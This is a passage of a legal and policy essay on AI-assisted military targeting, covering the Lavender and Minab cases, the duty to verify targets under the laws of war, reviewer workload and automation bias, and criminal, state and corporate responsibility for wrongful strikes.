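Their argument is philosophical, and they report no experiment, but it is a fair reply to the view that only a fully explained system can be safe. It works best when the reviewer has evidence to judge. In one of their examples, software marks a person as a threat, and a human watches the video and sees that he is unarmed. A reviewer given only a score and a name has no video to check. Feedback also matters, because an officer who never learns which of her approvals were wrong can become more confident over the years without getting better at reviewing.

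### Testing the whole workflow

Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Dorsey, who teaches international law, argue that testing the model alone is not enough. They want armies to test it together with its data, screens, operators and chain of command, at the speed of a real operation. Companies usually test models under controlled conditions, which reveals little about how a tired officer will use them.

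A model that is more accurate when tested alone can still lead to more wrong approvals once people review its nominations. For example, model A might be right 95% of the time, but its reviewers trust it so much that they catch only 10% of its errors. Model B is right 90% of the time and shows its evidence clearly, so its reviewers catch 70%. If neither group rejects any real targets, 4.5% of the approved nominations are wrong with model A and 3.2% with model B.

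The second Patriot shootdown in 2003 shows how a safeguard can fail in use. After the Tornado was lost, the US Army kept its launchers on standby so that a person had to act deliberately before they could fire. According to ARI, the tactical director then ordered the launchers to "ready" as a preparation, either not knowing or forgetting that the command would automatically trigger an engagement. Testing the radar software alone would have missed this problem, but a rehearsal with real crews might have found it.

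ARI also wants Congress to require certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. Each system would come with a model card listing its training data, its known gaps and failures, and the situations in which it should not be used. Lavender's training data reportedly included civil defence workers, which an accurate card might have revealed. A card would not have corrected the Minab record, because that error was in a database entry and unrelated to model training.

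An army could test a whole workflow by planting errors among the nominations, having its usual reviewers work at their usual pace for several days, and then investigating a sample of what they approved. People tend to be more careful when they know they are being tested, so the measured catch rate would probably be higher than in war, and the army would have to keep measuring after deployment. Gaube and colleagues recommend separate oversight of single decisions and of the system's overall behavior. Someone who monitors the totals can see that the share of rescue workers has doubled since last month, which a reviewer can't see from one ambulance driver's file.

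### An illustration with 500 nominations and 20 reviewers

In an invented example, software makes 500 nominations a day, and 20 reviewers each have ten hours to review them. If they divide the time equally, each nomination gets 24 minutes, with no time left for samples or follow-up. That may be enough to compare a building with a map and a recent image, but it will often be too little to establish who has a phone and who else is in the house.

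A more careful design might use the 200 hours like this:

| Task | Number per day | Time each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check dates, sources and missing evidence | 500 | 2 minutes | 17 |
| Fully examine a random sample | 30 | 2 hours | 60 |
| Standard review with an outside source | 60 | 1 hour | 60 |
| Deeper review where civilians are at risk, with a dissenter | 15 | 3 hours | 45 |
| Review planted errors | 8 | 1 hour | 8 |
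| Follow up earlier strikes and rejections | 5 | 2 hours | 10 |

The reviewers examine 105 real nominations properly, and the army must drop the other 395. Reviewers use the two-minute check to remove nominations with expired records or no prospect of an outside source, then choose among the rest according to the commander's priorities. Dropped nominations should lapse unless new evidence arrives, because another 500 will come the next day.

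This example assumes that 10% of all nominations are wrong. If the 24-minute reviews rely mostly on the file and catch 20% of the errors, the army approves about 40 wrong targets and 450 right ones a day. If the careful reviews catch 80% of the errors but also reject a tenth of the real targets, the army approves about two wrong targets and 85 right ones a day. The share of wrong targets falls from about 8% to 2.4%, but the army approves about 365 fewer real targets a day. The stopping rule would also halt approvals on about one day in three.

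The army would need about 75 reviewers to examine all 500 nominations to the same standard. If it has only 20, it still needs the random sample to know how often its software is wrong and to make the stopping rule work. The sample would be the most tempting thing to cut, because its 60 hours would be enough for 60 standard reviews.

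## Do the laws of war require someone to examine the evidence?

An army that adopted the more careful design for its 500 daily nominations would give up hundreds of real targets a day, so its commanders would want to know whether the law requires that design. The law requires attackers to verify their targets, but no treaty sets a minimum length for a review or lists what a reviewer must read. Lawyers disagree about whether anyone can verify a target without looking at the evidence.

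### The duty to verify and the rules on doubt

The main text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets the laws of war, published the official edition in *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010). Article 57(2)(a)(i) requires everyone who plans or decides upon an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that they are attacking a military objective and not civilians, civilian objects or anything under special protection. A building is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. Lawyers often call fighters military objectives too.

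Two more articles set rules for cases of doubt. Under Article 50(1), if there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, that person "shall be considered to be a civilian". Article 52(3) covers places that civilians normally use, such as houses, schools and places of worship. An attacker who is unsure whether the enemy is using such a place for military action must presume that it is not.

The Protocol binds 174 states, but not Israel, the United States or Iran. Those three are bound only by the parts that are also customary law, meaning rules that states follow because they believe the law requires it. The duty to verify is clearly one of those parts. The ICRC's 2005 study of customary law lists it as binding in wars between states and in wars against armed groups, so it applies in Gaza however lawyers classify the fighting there. The United States and Israel both accept a duty to take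 feasible precautions.

The rules on doubt are more contested. In 1999 the United States joined a treaty on mines that repeats Article 52(3) word for word, and the government had told the Senate that this rule was already customary. The government was less willing to presume that people are civilians. In a 1985 memo, the Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that such a presumption would help guerrillas, who benefit from looking like civilians. In its 2015 *Law of War Manual*, the Pentagon denied that customary law contained any such presumption, for people or for objects.

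The Pentagon reversed its position in July 2023. Its general counsel at the time, Caroline Krass, announced in Articles of War's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (2023) that commanders have a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. She added that the Manual gives the Department's view, not necessarily the whole government's. According to the ICRC's study, Israel holds that the presumption about objects applies only when the commander in the field considers the doubt significant. Britain also reads the rules as requiring substantial doubt.

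Some American lawyers disliked the change. In *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (Articles of War, 2023), Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts call the term "presumption" a misnomer. They object that soldiers must now start by treating everything around them as civilian, whereas the Protocol's presumptions apply only once doubt arises. In *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War* (2023), Voss considers the changes significant but confusing to apply.

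### What counts as feasible

When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that "feasible" means practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. The United States has accepted the same definition in at least one treaty, the mines treaty. Algeria's declaration, which WIPO reproduces, adds that the information and means available at the time also count. Under any of these definitions, a court should not blame a commander for missing something nobody could have found out before the attack.

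The best-known attempt to apply the duty to an air campaign came after NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999, when the prosecutor at the UN's war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) asked a committee whether she should investigate. ICTY's *Final Report to the Prosecutor* describes the duty to verify as "high but not absolute". A commander must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating intelligence, and must direct his forces to use the technical means they have to identify targets. He and his aircrews keep some discretion over which resources to use. The report is advice to a prosecutor, based mostly on public documents, and not a judgment, but lawyers cite it because there is so little else on the subject.

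The committee also referred to the "reasonable military commander", but in discussing how to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. In the 2003 Galić case, a trial chamber of the same tribunal applied a similar test to identifying targets. It held that an attacker may not target someone if a belief that the person is a combatant would be unreasonable given the attacker's circumstances and information. The American Manual requires both an honest belief and professional judgment that is reasonable in the circumstances. An officer who sincerely trusts a worthless score would meet the first requirement but not the second.

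None of this requires a commander to read raw intelligence. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol accepts that people who order attacks rely on what others tell them and cannot know every target personally. But it adds that they must ask for more information even if their doubt is slight, and that their evaluation of the information must include "a serious check of its accuracy". The commander can therefore delegate the examination but can't assume it has happened when it is nobody's job, as seems to have happened with the staff who expected Maven to notice old data.

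### Can a known average replace a check of each target?

The argument for checking every target starts from the treaty's wording, which requires an attacker to verify the objectives he is going to attack. An army may know that one name in ten on its list is wrong, but a reviewer cannot use that figure to identify which names those are. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) goes further and argues that an army cannot comply with the law if it uses a system whose behavior it does not sufficiently understand.

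The opposing argument is that the law lets the attacker decide how to verify a target. Under the American Manual, decision-makers may rely on information from other people, and no fixed standard of evidence or proof applies. Commanders have long acted on the word of informants, and an informant who has been right nine times out of ten has an error rate, just as an AI system does. The 1999 committee wrote that failing in a few cases does not necessarily make precautions inadequate if they work in a very high percentage of cases.

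That passage is the best legal support for relying on the Lavender sample, but it is weaker than it looks. The committee asked whether some failures showed that NATO's precautions were inadequate, not whether a good record could excuse NATO from taking them. The numbers are also very different. NATO flew 10,484 strike sorties, and Human Rights Watch documented 90 incidents in which civilians died, about one for every 116 sorties. By the officers' account, the Israeli army expected, before it dropped any bombs, that one name in ten would be wrong. These figures measure different things, since many of NATO's incidents involved real military targets, but the committee's reasoning hardly extends to a known error rate of 10%.

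The comparison with informants is harder to answer, because a score, like an informant's tip, is evidence about a particular person. The attacker's belief must be reasonable, but he must also have done everything feasible to test it. Suppose a reliable informant reports that the building on the market street is a weapons cache. A commander might reasonably believe him. But if a drone is available nearby and the commander doesn't ask its crew to look, he has not done everything feasible, even if the informant is right. Likewise, a tested score could justify a belief without excusing anyone from opening the file.

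William Boothby, a retired senior Royal Air Force lawyer, makes a related distinction in the same Articles of War series on the Manual. He thinks decision-makers must consider all the relevant information reasonably available to them, and then rely on whatever they find most reliable. On this view, an officer may read a file and decide that the score is the best evidence in it, but an officer who relies on the score without opening the file hasn't considered the other information.

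Boothby also disputes the Manual's treatment of cognitive bias. The Manual lists measures such as training and red-teaming, in which colleagues challenge a plan, as extra precautions that the law does not require. Boothby replies that if an army knows that bias leads to misidentified targets and that certain measures reduce it, the duty to take feasible precautions includes those measures. If he is right, an army that knows of the research on automation bias may be legally obliged to use dissenters or planted errors where practicable. Much of what researchers recommend as good practice would then be legally required, which may explain the Manual's caution.

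### An army that chooses its own pace

Less verification is feasible when there is less time. Soldiers under fire can't wait for a new satellite image, and Krass stressed that the law lets commanders act "at the speed of relevance". Human Rights Watch argues that an army which deliberately shortens the time for verification cannot use the lack of time as an excuse. These positions conflict only in some cases. The enemy sets the deadline when its missile crew is about to fire, but an army that wants a thousand strikes on the first day of a war it is starting has chosen its own deadline.

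A self-imposed deadline can still have a sound military reason. The Americans wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and a slower campaign might have cost American lives. Military considerations are part of the definition of feasibility, so a fast campaign is not necessarily a breach. But Article 57 also requires constant care to spare civilians throughout military operations, including when planners choose the pace. Planners who need surprise can check fixed targets in the months before the attack, and can begin with fewer targets if they can't check them all.

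New technology can also make the duty more demanding. Shoker and Dorsey argue that when technology makes an additional precaution feasible, an army's conduct should be judged against that higher standard. If software cuts the work of assembling a target list from five hours to five minutes, someone could use the time saved to look for a new image or search for the address. The army may have other uses for that time, but it would struggle to argue that faster software had made checking less practicable.

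### How certain must an attacker be?

States have described the certainty they require in different ways, including "reasonable certainty" in American rules for Iraq and "near certainty" for some counterterrorism strikes. Michael Schmitt, a professor of international law at the University of Reading, argues in his Articles of War piece on the Manual that the law sets no single threshold and that an attacker must be confident enough for the circumstances. In his view, an attacker may act with more doubt when the target is more valuable, but needs more certainty when a mistake would do more harm to civilians. The ICRC's guidance on civilians who take part in fighting also says that the certainty required depends on the available intelligence, the urgency, and the harm a mistake could cause.

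Under Schmitt's approach, attackers should need more certainty about the identity of a junior militant than of a senior commander, because killing him gains them less. The officers described the opposite practice with Lavender, where junior men got 20 seconds because they were not worth an intelligence officer's time. That makes sense as a way to ration staff, but if a target is too unimportant to justify the time it takes to identify him, it is hard to see how he justifies the risk of killing the wrong man's family.

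The approach also lets a doubtful tip about an important person justify a strike on weaker evidence, even though the tip may be wrong about his importance too. Schmitt would reduce the value of the target to reflect this uncertainty, and he thinks experienced officers usually do so by intuition. But they can do this only if they know how uncertain the information is. In the American intelligence agencies' standard vocabulary, "likely" can mean a probability of only 55%, but a commander may take it to mean something closer to 90%.

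A tested score of 80 that nobody examines might meet some of these standards, if the commander could reasonably accept a one-in-five chance of error. Few reasonable commanders should accept that chance when the target is a man at home with his children. An untested score of 80 could mean only a 40% chance that he is a member if engineers misjudged how many members were already on the list.

The American Manual forbids attacks based on mere speculation, and Boothby approves of its discussion of "signature strikes", in which an attacker selects people because their behavior fits a pattern. Selecting people by an untested score from phone records is uncomfortably close to a signature strike. A score looks more exact, but an officer who can't explain what it measures is still guessing.

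### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of the Protocol requires states to determine whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Such a review could catch a bad system before anyone uses it. States that have not joined the Protocol may dispute that customary law requires these reviews, though the United States reviews new weapons under its own rules.

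It is unclear whether the article covers decision support systems. On a narrow reading it does not, because Lavender is not itself a weapon, and armies don't review other information tools such as filing cabinets or telephones. On a broader reading, a "method of warfare" includes how an army chooses whom to attack, and a system that ranks a population for that purpose changes the method considerably. The broader reading seems better for software that nominates targets, since a fault in it can lead an army to strike the wrong house with a lawful weapon. It would be excessive for software that only translates or stores documents, although errors in those programs can also kill people.

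In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo urge regulators to look beyond autonomous weapons to the legal risks of software that supports human decisions, which regulators have overlooked. A review under Article 36 would reduce only some of those risks. If lawyers had examined Lavender when it was only an aid, they would not have reviewed the practice that officers describe after October 2023. The software might have been identical, but the threshold, the definition of a Hamas operative and the human checks had reportedly changed. A useful review would have to specify the checks it assumed, and someone would have to repeat it when commanders dropped them. A review would also have missed the false database record at Minab, as would a model card.

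### The Red Cross's position

The ICRC does not want to ban decision support systems. In its 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General, it accepted that they may reduce civilian harm if armies design and use them appropriately. It insisted that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and remain accountable for the decision, because the law binds the users, not the machine. The submission made 16 preliminary recommendations, according to the ICRC's *AI in Military Decision Making*.

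The ICRC is stricter about autonomous weapons, and since 2021 has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. In a working paper for UN talks in August, ICRC (2026) warned that such weapons could violate the protection of wounded, sick or surrendering combatants. The proposed ban doesn't cover software that recommends targets for a human to approve, but the reasons for the ban partly apply to such software, because a reviewer who sees only a name and a score also can't tell whether a man has been wounded or has surrendered.

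The campaign group Article 36, named after the rule on weapons reviews, thinks the existing law is not enough. *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* (Guyot and Moyes, 2026) sets out its view that states should stop using AI to recommend targets until they have agreed new rules that prevent such systems from being the primary basis for life and death decisions. These restrictions would settle the argument about averages more clearly than Article 57 does. They would also stop uses that might help civilians, such as software that both generates targets and searches for evidence against nominations.

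### A scored name and a man's voice

The officers said they took 20 seconds to check that a junior target was male and did not need to look at why Lavender had marked him. The Israeli military denies that this was its policy and says its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. If the analysts did so, these targets received the kind of examination that Article 57 demands. The legal argument below applies only if the officers' account is correct.

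Emelie Andersin, a doctoral researcher at Leiden University, concludes in *Israel's Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* (Articles of War) that such a superficial check cannot satisfy the law "under any circumstances", even if officers used it only occasionally. Her conclusion is convincing for this check, but "any circumstances" is a little too strong for short checks in general, because a soldier who sees a man aiming a rocket launcher needs much less than 20 seconds to identify him as a target.

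Confirming that a target is male provides little evidence that he is a militant. Suppose that 3% of a population are militants, all of them men, and that half the population is male. Learning that a randomly chosen person is a man raises the chance that he is a militant from 3% to only 6%. If almost everyone on a target list is a man, confirming a target's sex barely raises the chance. For the men on that list, the officer relies on Lavender as much after listening to the call as he did before.

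A lawyer defending the practice would cite the 90% sample, the shortage of staff and the emergency after 7 October. But the sample reportedly tested only whether people were affiliated with Hamas, and working for an armed group's government does not by itself make someone a lawful target.

The staff shortage is a better defence, because the duty to verify requires only what is feasible, and an army can't use analysts it does not have. But the officers' own accounts of their workload suggest that more checking was feasible. If those accounts are accurate, the practice breached the duty, even when the man targeted turned out to be a fighter.

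A mistaken identification could also distort the next legal step, in which an officer must judge before attacking whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. An officer who has mistaken a taxi driver for a fighter will leave the driver out of the civilian total and count his death as the military advantage.

### An old record of a school

The presumptions about doubt give little protection against a false record. Article 52(3) specifically mentions schools, but its presumption helps only if the attacker doubts what a building is. A planner who read that the site in Minab belonged to the Revolutionary Guards, and saw an old image that seemed to confirm it, may have had no doubt. The Pentagon's version starts from a presumption of protection, but information such as a database entry could rebut it. The duty to verify matters more here because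 it applies even when the attacker feels certain.

NATO had made a similar mistake on 7 May 1999, when its aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. According to American officials, the intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav agency that bought military supplies. An intelligence officer had its street address and tried to locate it using three maps and a navigation technique that gives only an approximate position. None of the maps showed the agency's building or the embassy's correct location.

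Reviewers compared the coordinates with the target sheet and the information an analyst had entered in the database. The tribunal's committee called this process circular because it could not reveal the original error. Nobody consulted anyone who might have known what the building was. One intelligence officer came to suspect that it was the wrong building, but the warning never reached a senior manager who could stop the strike.

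The ICTY committee recommended against a criminal investigation, partly because another agency had given the senior leaders wrong information. The committee did not rule that the review had been good enough. The case makes Minab harder to defend, because the United States had known for 27 years that reviewers who only compare a record with itself can approve the wrong building.

US officials have confirmed that AI helped analysts identify potential targets in Iran, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026), but no published finding shows that AI chose the school. Whether it did makes little difference to the duty to verify. The relevant fact is that the planners reportedly relied on an outdated record and old imagery, although an analyst had noted the change in a separate system in 2019.

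Much then depends on what "available information" means. Kobi Leins and Helen Durham, also writing in the Articles of War series, ask how far a commander can be expected to question data from satellites and private companies, and who is responsible for its accuracy, but they leave both questions open. For an individual officer, it may be fair to count only the information he could reasonably have found. For an army, available information must include more than what appeared on the screen, or the army could reduce its legal duty by showing its reviewers less. The United States had the 2019 note, and an effective intelligence system of the kind the 1999 committee described would have delivered it.

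On the facts reported so far, the UN mission was very probably right that the Americans did not adequately verify the target. An internet search for the school would have taken minutes, and the planners had chosen the date of the attack. Their best defence is that they had thousands of sites to check and no particular reason to suspect this one. One terrible mistake does not prove that the precautions for a whole campaign were inadequate, and the Pentagon's report may contain facts that help the planners.

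## Who is responsible when an unchecked recommendation is wrong?

An army can breach its duty to verify a target without any of its members committing a crime. Criminal courts try individuals, whose guilt depends mostly on what they knew and intended. When software recommends a target and several people pass the recommendation along, each may know only part of what makes the attack wrong.

Suppose the software gives the taxi driver who bought a militant's old phone a score of 83 on a day when the threshold is 80. The reviewer sees the score, hears a man's voice on a call and approves the name after 20 seconds. A commander approves the strike, and a bomb kills the driver, his wife and their two children at home. Israeli officers described this procedure, including the earlier sample in which one name in ten was wrong, and their army denies their account.

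| | Knew | Controlled | Could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | The score, the voice and perhaps the error rate | Whether this name went forward | Compared the voice with an older recording, or rejected the name |
| Approving commander | A short brief that called the driver a militant | Whether and when to strike | Asked who had checked his identity, and how |
| Officer who set the threshold | That a lower threshold adds weaker names | How many people the system marked | Had staff check a sample of the added names first |
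| Senior officer who dropped individual checks | The error rate, and that reviewers would no longer look for the errors | The procedure for every name | Kept the checks and accepted a shorter list |
| Developers | The training data, and that phones change hands | What the model used and the screen displayed | Displayed the date when someone last confirmed the phone's owner |
| State | Whatever its staff knew between them | Staffing, rules and the pace of the campaign | Assigned more analysts or slowed the campaign |

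None of the officers or engineers knew that the driver was a civilian, and this is the main obstacle to convicting any of them.

### Intent, knowledge and honest mistakes

The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that the International Criminal Court (ICC) applies, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians who are taking no direct part in the fighting. It does not make failing to verify a target a crime. Unless another provision says otherwise, Article 30 requires both intent and knowledge. A person intends a consequence if he means to cause it or "is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events". He must also know the relevant circumstances, for example that the person he is attacking is a civilian.

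The reviewer believed he was approving an attack on a militant. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility if it negates the mental element of the crime. The article does not require the mistake to be reasonable, so a sincere reviewer may have a defence even if a more careful colleague would have discovered the truth.

Coco (2023) warns in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility* that someone who trusts a machine too much may lack the mental element for a war crime. A reviewer who never plays a second call is therefore harder to convict than one who plays it and starts to worry. But a reviewer who recognises the machine's error and deliberately lets the attack proceed could hardly claim to have made a mistake. For example, the driver might mention on the call that he bought the phone last week, and the reviewer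 might realise that the machine is wrong about him but still approve him as a target.

The army's general approval of the list would not automatically excuse a reviewer who had the required intent. Under Article 33, a superior's order is a defence to a war crime only if the reviewer was legally obliged to obey it and did not know it was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful.

### What a known error rate can prove

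If the reviewer knows that one name in ten is wrong, he knows that the driver might be a civilian. But knowing that there is a 10% risk is far from being aware that a civilian death will occur in the ordinary course of events.

If each name has a 90% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the reviewer who approves 60 names in a day has about a 0.2% chance (0.9^60) of being right about all of them. He can be almost certain that he has approved at least one wrong person. The senior officer who adopts the procedure for 37,000 names can expect about 3,700 errors.

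A prosecutor could argue that this near certainty satisfies Article 30. But the officers are nearly certain only about the list as a whole, and the crime consists of directing an attack at civilians. In each attack they aimed at someone they thought was probably a militant. Generals in any long air campaign also know that some strikes will kill civilians by mistake, and if that knowledge proved intent, nearly all of them would be war criminals. Evidence that the senior officer could easily have removed most of the errors would make him look much worse, but it would mainly show that he was reckless.

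An error rate is stronger evidence against an officer when it concerns a particular group of names. In the earlier invented example, 93% of the names that the low threshold added were wrong. An officer who had seen that figure and still sent the added names to be bombed could not plausibly say he thought he was attacking militants. If the army had measured only the average error rate for the whole list, he could say he expected the new names to be about as reliable as the old ones. An army that does not test the names it adds therefore also fails to collect the best evidence against its own officers.

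The deaths of the driver's wife and children raise a separate question, because the army attacked him at home and could expect his family to be there. The Rome Statute makes it a crime to launch an attack knowing that it will cause incidental civilian harm "clearly excessive" compared with the expected military advantage. A prosecutor could use the army's own estimate of who was in the house to prove much of that knowledge. It would be hard to prove that three civilian deaths were excessive compared with the advantage of killing one junior militant, because the excess must be clear. The Statute lists this crime only for international armed conflicts, so the outcome could also depend on how the judges classify the war.

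According to *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026), the Israeli army used an experimental AI tool in late 2023 to estimate the location of Ibrahim Biari, a senior Hamas commander, from intercepted calls. Officers approved a strike despite internal warnings that it would require destroying several apartment buildings. The strike killed Biari and more than 125 civilians. Because the army identified him correctly, nobody can plead mistaken identity, and a court would mainly have to decide whether the expected harm was excessive.

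### Is recklessness enough?

A person is reckless if he knowingly takes an unjustified risk, and negligent if he fails to notice a risk he should have noticed. The senior officer who dropped the checks fits the definition of recklessness fairly well, since he knew from the sample how often the list was wrong.

The best precedent for prosecuting whoever approved the strike is the judgment against Stanislav Galić, the Bosnian Serb general whose troops shelled and sniped at civilians in besieged Sarajevo. According to the tribunal's summary, ICTY's *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), a person attacks civilians "wilfully" if he does so recklessly, but negligence is not enough. If the victim's status was in doubt, the prosecution must show that no reasonable person in the circumstances could have believed the victim was a combatant. The judges also accepted that attacks that strike civilians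 and military targets without distinction may count as direct attacks on civilians.

Under this test, the reviewer would point to the 90% figure and argue that a reasonable person could have believed it. The officer who lowered the threshold would have a weaker defense if he knew that most of the added names were wrong. But the Galić case concerned a long campaign of sniping and shelling against civilians, and nobody knows how its judges would have treated officers who sincerely thought they were bombing militants.

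Other judgments are less helpful to a prosecutor. In the 2005 Strugar judgment, quoted by the Case Matrix Network, another chamber of the same tribunal required an intent to make civilians the object of the attack, without deciding whether a lower standard could be enough. *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) reports that ICC judges required direct intent in a 2008 decision. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) also interprets Article 30 as excluding recklessness.

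A recklessness standard would not solve every case. The Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, a summary of Bo's earlier research, says that this lower standard would better capture someone who knowingly accepts the risk of killing civilians. It adds that most people working with such machines would probably not meet even that standard, partly because automation changes how they understand the risks. The reviewer may well be one of them, but the senior officer is less likely to be, because his own staff had measured the risk for him.

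### Commanders and developers

Article 28 seems to avoid the problem of intent. It makes a military commander responsible for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew or "should have known" about them and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. The senior officer should have known that his reviewers would approve civilians as targets.

But Article 28 applies only if the commander's forces committed a crime. If the reviewer and the aircrew sincerely mistook the driver for a militant, they probably committed no crime under the Rome Statute, and their commander would not be responsible under Article 28 either. He could still be responsible for his own orders, but the prosecution would again have to prove his intent.

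Scharf and Bazzy propose treating targeting software as a "digital subordinate". A commander has to train troops, intervene to prevent violations and punish those who commit them. For software, Scharf and Bazzy translate these duties into testing the system, monitoring it, stopping it when necessary and disciplining the people responsible for its failures. They would extend these duties to developers and procurement officers, who also influence what the system recommends.

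Comparing targeting software to a subordinate is sensible as advice. A commander would not let a new lieutenant nominate thousands of people without looking at his work, and shouldn't let software do so either. The comparison is much more doubtful as an interpretation of the Rome Statute, because software has no intent and cannot commit the crime that Article 28 requires. Article 22 also forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy, and a defence lawyer would argue that they should be equally cautious about treating software as a subordinate. States could make commanders liable for software as they are for subordinates by amending the treaty or their national laws.

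The approving commander in the example is harder to judge because he saw only a brief. *Human-in-the-loop Dilemmas* (Sharma, 2024) cites Israeli academics who say that an intelligence officer's assessment goes to a target room, where lawyers, engineers, operational advisers and more senior intelligence officers decide whether to attack. If such a room considered the driver, several people could have asked how anyone knew he was a militant. A commander who knew that the reviewers no longer checked would bear much more blame than one whose staff had assured him that they did.

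Developers are further from the strike, and there may be dozens of them. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, calls this the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a system that it is difficult to hold any one of them responsible for the crime. Even if a prosecutor found the engineer who left the date off the screen, convicting her of assisting a crime under Article 25 would require proof that she acted "for the purpose of facilitating" it. An engineer who wanted an accurate list of militants did not have that purpose, however careless her design.

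In +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, Matt Mahmoudi, a researcher at Amnesty International, says that technology companies whose products help the Israeli military risk being found guilty of aiding and abetting serious crimes. The ICC could not convict the companies themselves because it tries only individuals. It could try their executives, but prosecutors would again have to prove that the executives acted for the purpose of facilitating the crimes.

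### Which courts could hear a case?

The ICC can generally act if the alleged crime took place on the territory of a member state or the suspect is a national of one. Palestine joined in 2015, and the court's judges ruled in 2021 that its jurisdiction extends to Gaza. Israel, which is not a member, disputes the ruling. If it stands, an Israeli officer could in principle be tried in The Hague over the driver's death.

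In November 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. In their public summary, the judges focus on starvation and the denial of aid and do not discuss targeting software.

Neither Iran nor the United States has joined the ICC. To try anyone over Minab, the court would need Iran to accept its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council to refer the case, and the United States could veto a referral.

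The ICC is meant to complement national courts, so the countries whose officers carried out the strikes have the first opportunity to prosecute. Other countries may also have jurisdiction, because the Geneva Conventions require every party to prosecute or hand over people suspected of grave breaches, such as the wilful killing of protected persons, whatever their nationality. In practice, prosecutors in those other countries usually need the suspect to enter their country, and they would have the same difficulty proving what he knew.

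Bo wrote in May 2025 that nobody had yet faced prosecution for war crimes committed with autonomous weapons or other AI-enabled targeting systems. The UN mission's September 2026 finding on Minab goes further than anything before it, but a fact-finding mission can't convict anyone or order compensation.

### When the state is responsible

A state can be responsible for an unlawful attack even if no officer is found guilty. Under the general rules that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a state is responsible for an act that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations, and the acts of its armed forces are attributable to it. The Rome Statute expressly leaves state responsibility unaffected.

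The driver's relatives would therefore need to show that the army had failed to take a feasible precaution. They would not need to establish which officer knew about the error rate and which saw only the brief, and sincerity would not be a defence. The error rate would be much stronger evidence in their claim than in a criminal trial, because it shows that the army knew there were mistakes to find.

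A responsible state owes reparation, but victims' relatives may have nowhere to claim it. The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states, and only with their consent. Courts in other countries usually grant a state immunity for what its armed forces did in a war. American law excludes claims arising from combat in wartime, and Israeli law bars most claims over combat operations.

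Governments sometimes pay compensation without a conviction. After the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the United States apologised and agreed to pay China $28 million and the families of the dead and injured $4.5 million, according to the Yugoslavia tribunal committee's report. But the payments depended on China's ability to press the claim, which a taxi driver's family lacks.

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, has proposed a system of "war torts" in which states would compensate civilians for harm in war even when the attack was lawful. Civilians would not have to prove intent or a missed precaution, and armies would have a financial reason to find errors before a strike. But states that kill many civilians would be hard to persuade.

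### Suing the company that made the software

A software company has no state immunity and may have the money to pay damages, but in the United States it can share some of the government's protection from lawsuits. Under the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in Boyle v. United Technologies, a military supplier is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers that only the supplier knew about.

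Suppose the relatives argue that the screen was defective because it didn't show when anyone had last confirmed who owned the phone. If the army had specified that screen, the company could use the Boyle defence. It could also say that the software had correctly processed an outdated phone record, much as Palantir disclaimed responsibility for the underlying data after Minab. To answer these arguments, the relatives would need technical records that the government could withhold as state secrets.

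Contractors who work closely with soldiers have also argued that they cannot be sued when they were part of combat activities under military command. In 2009 a federal appeals court in Washington rejected Iraqi detainees' claims against private contractors on that ground. But in November 2024 a jury in Virginia ordered the contractor CACI to pay $42 million to three former detainees of the Abu Ghraib prison, 16 years after the case began. Those men had survived and could testify about what had happened to them, whereas the driver's relatives may never learn that software had given him a score.

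### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. He argued that the makers and operators of a machine that learns may be unable to predict or control its behavior, and that blaming them would then be unfair. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. In his view, nobody could justly blame the programmer or the commander for a choice the machine made by itself, and punishing the machine would be meaningless. Because he thought a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for deaths, he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

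Lawyers have extended the idea to people who rely on software. In *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*, Jain (2021) says the gap arises when an algorithm, or a human relying on one, carries out the act and no human has the mental element of the crime.

The driver's case fits Jain's legal version much better than the philosophical one. The officers knew that phones changed hands, their staff had measured the error rate, and a person approved the strike, so his death did not result from an unexpected output of a learning machine. It may be hard to punish any of them under criminal law, but that doesn't make their conduct blameless.

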